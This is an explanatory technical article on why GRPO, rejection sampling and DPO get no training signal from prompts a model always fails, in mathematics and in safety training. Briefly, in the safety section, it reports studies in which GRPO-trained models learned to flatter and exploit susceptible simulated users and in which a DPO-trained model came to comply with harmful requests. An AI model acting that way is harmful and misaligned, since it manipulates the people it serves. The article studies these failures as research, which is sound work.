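# Prompts a model always fails: a blind spot in choosing alignment training data from its own answers

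## How training on a model's own answers loses the prompts it always fails

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), samples one according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including whether it follows instructions, does arithmetic correctly, and refuses dangerous requests.

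The most direct kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. But good answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one, so much post-training uses the model's own answers. The trainer samples several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) makes the better-scored answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The grader can be a program that checks a final number, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. Answers from the model in its current state are usually called on-policy data.

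Training a model on its own answers to a prompt requires some of them to score better than others. If every answer is equally bad, the scores give no direction for updating the model, so the prompt contributes nothing to training even though the model always fails on it.

The success rate, p, is the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the desired behaviour on a given prompt. The answers sampled for one prompt in one training step form a group, often of 8 or 16. A group is a uniform failure if none of its answers show the desired behaviour, and a uniform success if they all do. Uniform failure describes only the sampled answers, so a group can fail uniformly by chance even when p is well above zero.

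### GRPO, rejection sampling and DPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the trainer samples a group of G answers (64 in that paper), and the grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with its own group:

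A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Every token in answer i is assigned the advantage A_i. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Take a group of eight with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that one answer is right. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. That is a strong push towards a single lucky success. Now suppose that all eight are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula asks for zero divided by zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, a training method for hard mathematics problems, follow the standard convention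 and set every advantage in such a group to zero. Some versions, such as the formula in *Stable-MM-R1* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator, which comes to the same thing. The eight answers took as much computing to generate as any others, and their rewards contribute nothing. (GRPO also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. It still acts, but it pulls towards the reference model, which was presumably failing the prompt too.)

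*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of rejection sampling, a simpler method that samples several answers per prompt, keeps only those with the highest reward (typically the correct ones), and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, none is kept, and the prompt adds nothing to the training data. Keeping the top-scored answer regardless of its score would be worse, because it would train the model to imitate a wrong answer.

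Rejection sampling is crude but works rather well. In tests, it raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. So most of the gain was available from correct answers that the model already produced some of the time. A refined version of the method learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers lost variety sooner and GRPO overtook it later in training. Losing variety matters particularly for prompts the model always fails, because a first success on them has to come from an unusual answer.

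Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works on pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where π is the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is the same quantity under a frozen reference model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two answers.

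A common method makes the pairs from the model's own samples. *HelpSteer2* (2024) took 20,000 prompts, sampled ten answers to each, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes an iterative form of DPO that discards pairs whose scores tie. With pass-or-fail grading, a prompt the model always fails produces only ties. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired right ones with wrong ones. It generally skipped any prompt whose solutions were all right or all wrong. For one collection of school mathematics problems, it added a human-written solution to the right ones, so problems the model always failed could still yield pairs. A collection of science questions had no written solutions, so any question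 the model never answered correctly was left out of the training.

A reward model that scores on a continuous scale, however, rarely gives exact ties, so even ten bad or unsafe answers will yield a "preferred" one. The prompt then stays in the training data, but the model learns from it only the difference between bad and worse answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved that if a good answer lies outside the distribution that supplies the pairs, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. This is an idealisation, because answers in a real network share parameters, and a push towards one answer also moves others that resemble it. Still, nothing in the pairs favours the missing answer. The paper's formula for the model that minimises the loss leads to the same conclusion. That model is the reference model, reweighted by the ratio of the preferred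 answers' distribution to the rejected answers' distribution, raised to the power 1/β. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training returns the reference model.

### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose that the grading is pass or fail and that the G answers are independent draws. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only sort from which GRPO learns anything, is therefore

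1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate p | All eight wrong | All eight right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| 0.183 | 0.199 | about 0 | 0.801 |
| 0.01 | 0.923 | about 0 | 0.077 |
| 0.0008 | 0.994 | about 0 | 0.006 |

When the model answers a prompt correctly 50% of the time, almost every group of answers is useful for training. At a 1% success rate, about one group in 13 is useful. At 0.08%, only about one in 157 is, so the trainer must generate more than 1,250 answers on average to get one group that changes the model.

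The 0.08% and 18.3% success rates in the table come from Hou (2026), *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, which trained a small open model with one billion parameters on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Before training, the model got 0.08% of answers right with a prompt that described the required format but gave no examples. 62.6% of its outputs had the requested tags, but the tags contained things like a repetition of the question or fragments of web-page code. Hou calculated that at a 0.08% success rate, about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would be informative. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters, raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups should be informative. Training with this prompt then more than doubled the model's accuracy.

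The 80% figure is a little high because it treats every question as equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, and those the model nearly always or nearly never gets right seldom produce a mixed group, so the true share must be lower for the same average accuracy. The run's records fit this. In the first step, 184 of 256 answers (72%) were in mixed groups with one random seed and 112 of 256 (44%) with the other, though these figures are rough because each comes from only 32 groups.

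When the starting success rate is very low, the outcome also depends heavily on chance. A third prompt, the bare question with a request to box the final answer, started at 0.23%, or about 0.6 right answers among the 256 at each step. After 80 steps with identical settings, one seed had reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%. Most of that difference came from which few answers happened to be right early on.

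The formula is symmetrical in p and 1−p, so a prompt that the model gets right 99 times in 100 yields mixed groups as rarely as one it gets wrong 99 times in 100. In GRPO, eight right answers give advantages of zero, just as eight wrong answers do. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, describe the two cases as twin failure modes at opposite ends of difficulty. DPO also runs short of pairs when the model is usually right. In the science-question experiment by Pang and colleagues, the supply of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 over three rounds because the model was getting fewer questions wrong. Rejection sampling differs because it keeps all eight right answers and continues to train the model on them.

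A count of the groups without a signal therefore mixes prompts the model always solves with prompts it always fails. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts gave a signal. In one of their two datasets, this was after a filter had removed prompts that looked too easy or too hard. Many of the prompts without a signal were ones the model had mastered. Prompts also moved between categories as the model changed, so the initial sorting became outdated. The group's average score distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 when every answer fails and 1 when every answer succeeds, but subtracting the average removes that information.

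### Why the expected update shrinks with the spread of scores

One might hope that the trouble is only one of sampling, and that a trainer who could average over every possible answer would recover a useful update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed otherwise before GRPO existed. Write V(x) for the model's expected reward on prompt x. The gradient of V(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises this reward fastest, and its length says how strongly the prompt pulls on the model. They proved that

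length of the gradient of V(x) ≤ 6 · L · γ · (std of the reward on x)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how sharply the network's outputs respond to its parameters. When the scores of the model's likely answers barely differ, the gradient is close to zero, and the average score does not enter into it. A prompt on which the model is uniformly terrible pulls no harder than one on which it is uniformly excellent.

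With pass-or-fail grading, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.028 at p = 0.0008. This reduces the bound on the update to about a seventh, and the update itself tends to shrink faster. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected update is a sum over the right answers alone, each weighted by its probability, so the total weight is p, which falls by a factor of 625 over the same range. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets this (hence the +2.65 for a lone success), but only when a success has been sampled.

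Razin and colleagues tested the theory on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models by present standards. Three datasets contained a considerable number of prompts whose answers earned poor rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause. The usual optimiser, Adam, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the update for the batch as a whole, and these prompts still contribute a negligible share. Razin and colleagues expected the problem when training tries to reverse something the model already does, which is an important case for alignment. Nearly all of the model's probability is then on answers with the same bad score. Supervised fine-tuning need not stall here, because its good answers come from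 outside the model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ruled out the possibility that a small gradient at the start quickly grows. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be very slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, and a less accurate one that spreads the scores out can work better. The same reward model can also work well for one language model and give another almost no training signal, so whether a prompt is informative depends on both the model and the grader. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, which no real run has, but experiments with ordinary sampling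 on models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with them.

### Why a learned baseline does not help

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, compares it with the reward that a second network, the critic, estimates the model is likely to earn on that prompt. The critic is usually about as large as the model and, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), roughly doubles the memory a run needs, which is why GRPO omits it. An obvious repair is to bring the critic back, so that a group of eight zeros still produces an update. If the critic predicted 0.1, every answer would have an advantage of −0.1.

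That update lowers the probability of the eight wrong answers, but the scores contain no information about which other answers should gain it. On a prompt with p near zero, almost everything else the model might write is also wrong, so most of the probability moves to other wrong answers.

Even this push averages to zero. The expected contribution of a baseline b to the update is b times the sum of π(y)∇log π(y) over all possible answers y. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that this property makes a baseline legitimate, because a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer changes the noise in the update but not the average. If p is zero, the average update from the rewards is therefore zero with any such baseline. The critic also learns during training, so on a prompt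 that always scores 0, its prediction moves towards 0 and so do the advantages. The 2023 vanishing-gradient theorem also covers PPO.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, seem to claim the opposite. They replace the group average with a running estimate of each prompt's value, which they say gives a stable learning signal for every sample. The claim is reasonable for groups whose answers all receive the same reward by chance. If the model succeeds on a prompt 30% of the time, a group of eight answers will still all be wrong about 6% of the time, and a running estimate of 30% correctly marks those answers as worse than expected. But if the model has never succeeded on a prompt, the estimate is zero, and failed answers still give no signal. *Zero Collapse* (2026) reports something similar in a different setting, where a positive baseline steadied learning near a threshold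 at which the model still sampled both rewarded and unrewarded actions. In both cases, the baseline helps maintain a success rate that is already above zero. There is also a theoretical reason not to expect much more from a better critic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's performance approaches, in the limit, that of an algorithm with access to the true value function.

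Forcing an update from an all-wrong group may make training worse. Xiong and colleagues tested something close to this by scoring right answers +1 and wrong ones −1 with no baseline, so an all-wrong group pushed down every answer in it. Scoring wrong answers 0 would have conveyed the same information about correctness but produced no update from that group. Removing the all-wrong prompts gave the largest improvement of any change they tried, while removing the all-right ones did little. They concluded that GRPO's advantage over the plain method comes largely from dropping the all-wrong prompts. However, subtracting the group's mean also reduces an all-wrong group's scores to zero, and that variant did not raise the reward. These updates do seem harmful in their setup, but their explanation of GRPO's success seems less settled than they suggest.

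### Four causes of an observed zero

Eight zeros in a row can arise in at least four ways, and a remedy that suits one may be useless for another.

The simplest reason a prompt gets no right answers is that too few were sampled. If the model gets a prompt right one time in ten, all eight answers in a group will still be wrong 43% of the time. In the GSM8K study, Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 questions from the untrained model, using the prompt with worked examples. Only 21% of the answers were right, but 77% of the questions had at least one right answer among the 32. Many of those questions would have had no right answers in a smaller group.

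In other cases the model can produce the behaviour but rarely does so on the given prompt. The jump from 0.08% to 18.3% is the clearest example, since only the text in front of the question changed. Liu and colleagues found a milder effect in *SCOPE-RL*. They put a chain of sub-questions, without answers, before each mathematics problem, and accuracy on the main problem was higher than with the original prompt. Accuracy rose further as the model got more of the opening sub-questions right. How much of this was hidden ability is debatable, because breaking a problem into steps is part of solving it, and the sub-questions supplied some of those steps.

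Sometimes the model does lack the ability a prompt requires, but this can be hard to establish. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a possible case using a graph-search puzzle. The model receives a list of connections describing a star with ten arms, each ten steps long, and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Existing methods fail on this puzzle. Earlier work had shown that models of this type struggle to output the path directly but can search the graph effectively if they write out intermediate steps, so the model may lack the habit of writing out steps more than the ability to search. Deciding which it lacks takes evidence from outside the group.

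Finally, the task or the grader may be faulty. The question may have no correct answer, the reference answer may be wrong, or the checking program may reject a right answer because of its formatting. Neither more sampling nor better teaching helps with such a prompt, and if training did get the model to pass, the model would have learned the error.

There is little direct evidence on this cause. Hou tested two kinds of bad grader. In the first test, the grader's verdict was flipped at random 10% of the time, and GRPO kept 91% of its normal gain with one seed and 106% with the other. Random flips do affect prompts the model always fails, because a group of eight wrong answers then has a 57% chance of containing at least one false success. But the false successes fall on different wrong answers, so their effects should largely average out. A wrong reference answer makes the grader reject the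 right answer every time, so that error does not average out. In the second test, the grader checked only the format. The model learned to pass 97% of the time, but its accuracy ended at 26% and 22.5% in two runs, compared with 44% with the proper grader. At a 97% pass rate, about 78% of groups of eight would be graded as all correct, although most of the answers in them were wrong.

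## Uniform failure in safety and preference training

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where a failed answer is a wrong number. In safety training, an answer fails if it helps with a harmful request instead of declining or steering the person towards something harmless. A developer most needs to change the model's behaviour on prompts where it gives only unsafe answers.

### Groups in which every answer is unsafe

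In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for uniform failure. They applied ordinary GRPO to models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. The model answered each harmful request eight times, and the reward recorded only whether an answer was safe. Half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe and so did not train the model towards safety. Any entirely safe groups would add to the share that gave no training signal.

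If every prompt had the same roughly 8.3% chance of a safe answer, half of all groups of eight answers would be entirely unsafe, since 0.917^8 is roughly 0.5. Real prompts differ, so the entirely unsafe groups more likely come from a mix of requests the model almost never handles safely and requests it sometimes handles safely but didn't in these eight draws. The figure therefore doesn't show how many prompts have a success rate of zero.

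Chen and colleagues argue that safety training is especially prone to this because post-training makes a model's behaviour consistent. Two chains of reasoning can differ widely and still both end in help, or both in refusal, so varied text produces little variety in the scores. Their first theorem is the mixed-group formula with "safe" in place of "correct". They add the claim that post-training drives success rates towards 0 or 1, which is plausible, although they argue for it and don't measure it prompt by prompt.

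The same limit can prevent a model from learning harmful behaviour. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GRPO to train 11 chat models on conversations with simulated users, half of whom gave high ratings to answers that encouraged harmful habits or flattered their politics. In a therapy setting, several of the larger safety-trained models learned little or no harmful behaviour, while two seven-billion-parameter base models without safety training learned a lot of it. Eshuijs et al. suggest this is because GRPO can reinforce only answers the model already samples, and safety training had made harmful ones rare.

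This protection was unreliable. One four-billion-parameter model showed no sign of targeting the susceptible users for the first half of training, but ended up exploiting them more than the two smallest models in its family did. In the other two settings, larger models learned more harmful behaviour than smaller ones. A behaviour missing from early samples, good or bad, can evidently still appear later.

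### What an entropy bonus does without a safety signal

Chen and colleagues also found that the rate of unsafe answers to difficult harmful prompts stayed high during training, while those answers became more varied in meaning. They measured this variation with semantic entropy, which rises little when answers are only rewordings of each other.

Their second theorem offers an explanation. Besides the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, many versions of GRPO include an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. When all the advantages are zero, only these two terms remain:

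J = −λ_KL · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

Here KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the model π has moved from the reference model, H(π) is the model's entropy, and the two λs are weights. Neither term depends on whether an answer is safe. Now suppose that the model can reach only a set of unsafe answers, all with the same reward. The theorem gives the distribution over that set that maximises J:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

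The derivation expands both terms and collects the parts containing log π. The objective then has one term that favours answers the reference model already favours, with weight λ_KL, and another that favours an even spread of probability, with weight λ_KL + λ_H. At the optimum, log π* equals α times log π_ref plus a constant. If λ_KL and λ_H are both positive, α is below 1. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 brings them closer together, so the entropy of π* is at least as high as that of the reference model.

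Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1 in their main experiments, so α is 1/2 and the formula takes square roots. Suppose the reference model gives only three answers, all unsafe, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots, rescaled to sum to 1, are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The most common answer becomes less likely, the two rarer ones become more likely, and the entropy more than doubles, but the chance of an unsafe answer is still 100%.

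The amount of flattening depends on the weights. With λ_KL at 1 and λ_H at 0.01, α would be 0.99 and the flattening would be barely noticeable. With no entropy bonus, α is 1 and the optimum is the reference model.

The theorem also assumes that safe answers are out of reach, which is its most important condition. If the set included a safe answer with a reference probability of 0.0001, taken from the rarest unsafe answer, the same square-root rule would raise it to about 0.7%. This number is only illustrative, because a real model has vastly more than four possible answers. At that rate, a safe answer would sometimes appear in a group, and GRPO would then reinforce it strongly. The theorem therefore shows that entropy doesn't favor safe answers, but it doesn't rule out that entropy could help a model find them.

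The rise in variety does not confirm the theorem either. Training might also have suppressed the most common unsafe answers wherever a safe one happened to appear, leaving the remaining answers more varied. A run without the entropy bonus would help separate the explanations, but the paper's ablations remove only parts of its proposed remedy and keep the bonus.

### Graded scores and the least bad answer

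With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of answers that are all unsafe has no effect on the model. Many alignment graders instead score answers on a scale, so such a group can still train the model toward the unsafe answers that score higher.

For example, four answers to a harmful request might get safety scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lowest acceptable score is 0.5, all four are unacceptable. The table compares their GRPO advantages with those of a group that contains two fully safe answers.

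| | Group with no acceptable answer | Group with two safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Advantages | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

The advantages are identical because subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. The calculation doesn't use the acceptable level of 0.5, so GRPO reinforces an answer scoring 0.2 as strongly as it would a perfect one. Without the division, the push would be a tenth as large as in the safe group, but in the same direction.

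A filter that keeps prompts with high reward variance does not solve this. If four answers to a prompt score 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.2, but every answer fails. If they score 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55, the standard deviation is only 0.05, but two answers pass. The filter would rank the first prompt higher, although only the second gives the model acceptable answers to learn from.

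In *GRPO++*, a small study of models that diagnose skin diseases from photographs, Swapnil, Saha and colleagues (2025) use "advantage collapse" for a group of wrong answers with equal scores and "error reinforcement" for a group of wrong answers with unequal scores. Error reinforcement occurs because, when scores are unequal, at least one wrong answer must score above the group's mean. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they track training. They count all-unsafe groups and, separately, the all-unsafe groups whose largest advantage is below 0.05. Counting only the collapsed groups would miss the all-unsafe groups that reinforce an unsafe answer.

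Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that 18% of the sampled answers in a batch from early in a GRPO run had failed but still received a positive advantage. The task was judging which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct, so the figure may not apply to safety. But failed answers can receive a positive advantage when the group's average score is well below the passing mark, which should be common wherever a model mostly fails.

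Their remedy is to compare each answer's score with the group average or the passing mark, whichever is higher. In the example above, the baseline becomes 0.5 and the advantages, before any division, are −0.4, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.3. A failed answer's own score therefore no longer makes it more likely. But the group still contains no acceptable answer for the model to move towards, and a learned baseline has the same problem.

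It is less clear how much harm the reinforcement does. Garg and colleagues found that their correction lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem used in training and raised it by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the other kind. These differences are small, and the correction also changed the updates in groups that did contain successes.

Whether partial credit helps probably depends largely on why one bad answer outscores another. If an answer scores 0.2 because it leaves out the most dangerous details, reinforcing it may gradually lead the model to refuse. If it scores 0.2 because it gives full instructions followed by a warning, the model may only learn to add warnings.

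### DPO pairs made of two unsafe answers

DPO can have the same problem because its loss uses the ranking of the two answers but not their scores. If a trainer pairs the best and worst of the four answers above, with scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the pair enters the loss exactly as a pair with scores of 1 and 0 would. At the start of training, when the model and the reference model are the same, both pairs have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the same weight in the update.

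Published methods for building alignment data use relative rules of this sort. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that scored answers to safety-related prompts from 1 to 5. The trainers then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, looking for large differences in score. A prompt whose answers scored from 1 to 3 could satisfy that rule. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), which trains small models, first selects prompts whose answers vary enough in helpfulness or safety. It then prefers the most helpful answer to the least helpful and stores their safety scores for a separate term in the loss. This selection also depends on how far apart the answers are, so a prompt with no safe answer can easily pass.

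There is direct evidence that such pairs are common in at least one widely used dataset. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training. Its labels mark which of two answers is safer, but the safer answer can still be unsafe. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, they found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to conceal a licence plate to get free petrol, and the preferred answer gives advice on hiding it.

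Kumar and colleagues say that the labels are "effectively inverted", which seems too strong for most of the data. Only 2.1% of the rejected answers were safe, so at most 2.1% of the pairs can prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one, and at least 80% must compare two unsafe answers. In those pairs, the label may well identify the worse answer correctly, but a developer would want neither. The judge was probably not too strict, because two of the researchers labelled 200 model outputs without seeing its verdicts and settled on 112 as unsafe, compared with the judge's 100.

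Training on such pairs doesn't always fail. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026) trained three models with DPO on 10,000 prompts from the same collection, using the collection's own preference pairs as a baseline. They describe these pairs as contrasting safe answers with unsafe ones, which is doubtful given Kumar and colleagues' count, unless the pairs they selected happened to be much cleaner. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, an Alpaca model trained this way still gave harmful answers 66% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 0.06% of the time. Apparently, some models, perhaps those already inclined to refuse, can learn to refuse altogether from being trained to prefer the less harmful of two answers.

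An absolute safety standard for the preferred answer stops the model from learning to imitate unsafe answers, but it also leaves some prompts out of the training data. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps a safety pair only if the two answers differ clearly in risk and the preferred answer is safe enough by a fixed standard. The second condition removes every prompt for which the model produced no safe answer, so the data again omits the prompts the model always fails.

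Zhang and colleagues' method samples 50 answers to each prompt, scores them for helpfulness and harm, and looks for a preferred answer among the safe ones. If none are safe, it discards the prompt from the safety data. Fifty answers are much more likely than eight to include a rare safe one. If 5% of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, the prompt has only an 8% chance of being discarded, but at 1% the chance is still about 61%. To keep more prompts, the method also accepts as safe some answers whose harm scores narrowly miss the original threshold. The paper gives no count of the discarded prompts, so a reader can't tell how much of the dataset the model never learned from.

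DPO can also go wrong when both answers are good. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) lists harmful prompts for which a model produced two refusals. After being trained to prefer one refusal to the other, the model complied with the request. DPO controls the gap in probability between the two answers, but not where the rest of the probability goes.

### A minimum score for benchmarks

Evaluations can leave out complete failures too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model to train and three to five benchmarks on which the agents were to improve its scores. They accepted a combination of failure and model only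 if the model, before this training, scored above 0.05 and below 0.9 on every safety benchmark, where 1 is perfect behaviour. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 gradable examples.

The upper limit leaves room for improvement. The lower limit is needed because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability, in which case the benchmark would not be measuring alignment. This is a sensible precaution with models of two to seven billion parameters. A model that can't follow a task's format will fail the task even if it is well aligned, and that failure shouldn't count against the training method.

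But a model that has the ability and always misbehaves would get the same score. The rule excludes both cases, so the study can't show whether its methods would work on a nearly total failure. Most of the methods drew on the target model's own answers, which are least useful when nearly all of them are failures. When the researchers discuss failures that their approach may miss, they mention new or rare ones, which doesn't cover a failure that occurs almost every time.

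The limit applies to a benchmark's average, so the benchmark can still include prompts that the model always fails, and the overall score doesn't show what happens to them. The study measures progress by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score a method closes. Suppose a model starts at 0.3, always fails 40% of the prompts, and behaves well half the time on the rest. A method that perfects only the rest would raise the score to 0.6 and close 43% of the gap, but the model would still always fail the other 40% of prompts.

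## The case for leaving such prompts out

Dropping a prompt the model always fails is the simplest option, and it frees computing time for other prompts. Many training pipelines do this, and there are good reasons for it.

Generating answers takes up most of the time in this kind of training. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took about 104 of the 122 seconds in each GRPO training step. Prompts of middling difficulty almost always give groups with both right and wrong answers, and they give the largest expected updates, so sampling them makes better use of a fixed amount of compute. Some prompts that a model never solves have a wrong answer key, and others are so far beyond the model that more sampling would not produce a correct answer.

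### Filtering after sampling

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The trainer draws 512 prompts, samples 16 answers to each, and discards every group of answers that is all right or all wrong. It keeps drawing prompts until it has 512 mixed groups, then updates the model. If half of all groups are discarded, filling one batch takes about 1,024 prompts and 16,384 answers.

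DAPO's filter loses no training signal when it drops a prompt whose answers all failed, because GRPO would have given those answers advantages of zero anyway. The filter also makes the updates less noisy, because DAPO fills every batch with mixed groups, while ordinary GRPO updates the model on however many it happens to get.

Yu and colleagues tested DAPO on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two or three problems, averaged over 32 attempts. It's also unclear how much of it came from removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong, because Yu and colleagues didn't test that separately. They introduced the filter mainly because, as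 training went on, the model was getting more and more prompts right on every attempt.

Xiong and colleagues tested the filter on Reinforce, their plain method without a baseline, which makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. Removing all groups whose answers were all right or all wrong raised a Qwen model's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 53.9% to 56.4%, and a smaller Llama model's from 24.2% to 28.5%. GRPO scored 56.3% and 28.4%. But the filter removed Reinforce's update on all-wrong groups, which seems to have been harmful. GRPO makes no update on those groups, so the same filter would probably help it less.

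*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling requires more computation because it generates more answers. Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, since the model needed fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues found that DAPO used 905 GPU-hours and GRPO used 528, but they ran every method for 1,000 steps, so DAPO could not save time by finishing early.

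Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, object that dynamic sampling skews what the model learns from hard prompts. They prove that it multiplies the average advantage of a right answer by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of a wrong answer by 1/(1 − (1−p)^(G−1)). With a success rate p of 0.1 and a group size G of 8, the factors are 1.00 for right answers and 1.92 for wrong ones. They argue that the model therefore learns to avoid its mistakes more than to repeat its rare successes.

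The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The average penalty for a wrong answer rises only because the filter removes the all-wrong groups, where the penalty is zero. The filter doesn't change the advantages within each remaining group, and they still sum to zero. As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of right answers in any group where fewer than half are right. Their method beat the next best by about 5 points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks, so reinforcing rare successes more strongly may well help, but it does nothing for a prompt with no successes.

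### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling can identify a useless group only after the model has generated its answers. Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, tries to predict this from the text of the question. It adds a small network, built on the older language model BERT, that estimates what share of the model's answers will be right. For the first 100 steps, training runs as ordinary GRPO while the estimator learns from the actual scores. After that, the trainer samples answers only to questions with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimator keeps learning from those answers.

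With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DEPO averaged 39.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for GRPO and 39.8% for DAPO. It used about as many GPU-hours as GRPO. DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling gave the best result, 40.3%, and used 41% fewer GPU-hours than standard DAPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller, from 0.3 to 1.5 points depending on the training data. They were smallest on the dataset where most questions already suited the model.

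The band from 0.2 to 0.8 discards many questions that could have been useful. If a question has a success rate of 0.1, a group of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones 57% of the time, yet DEPO would skip the question if its estimate were accurate. Zhao and colleagues call the band a heuristic, and found that filtering too aggressively lowered accuracy.

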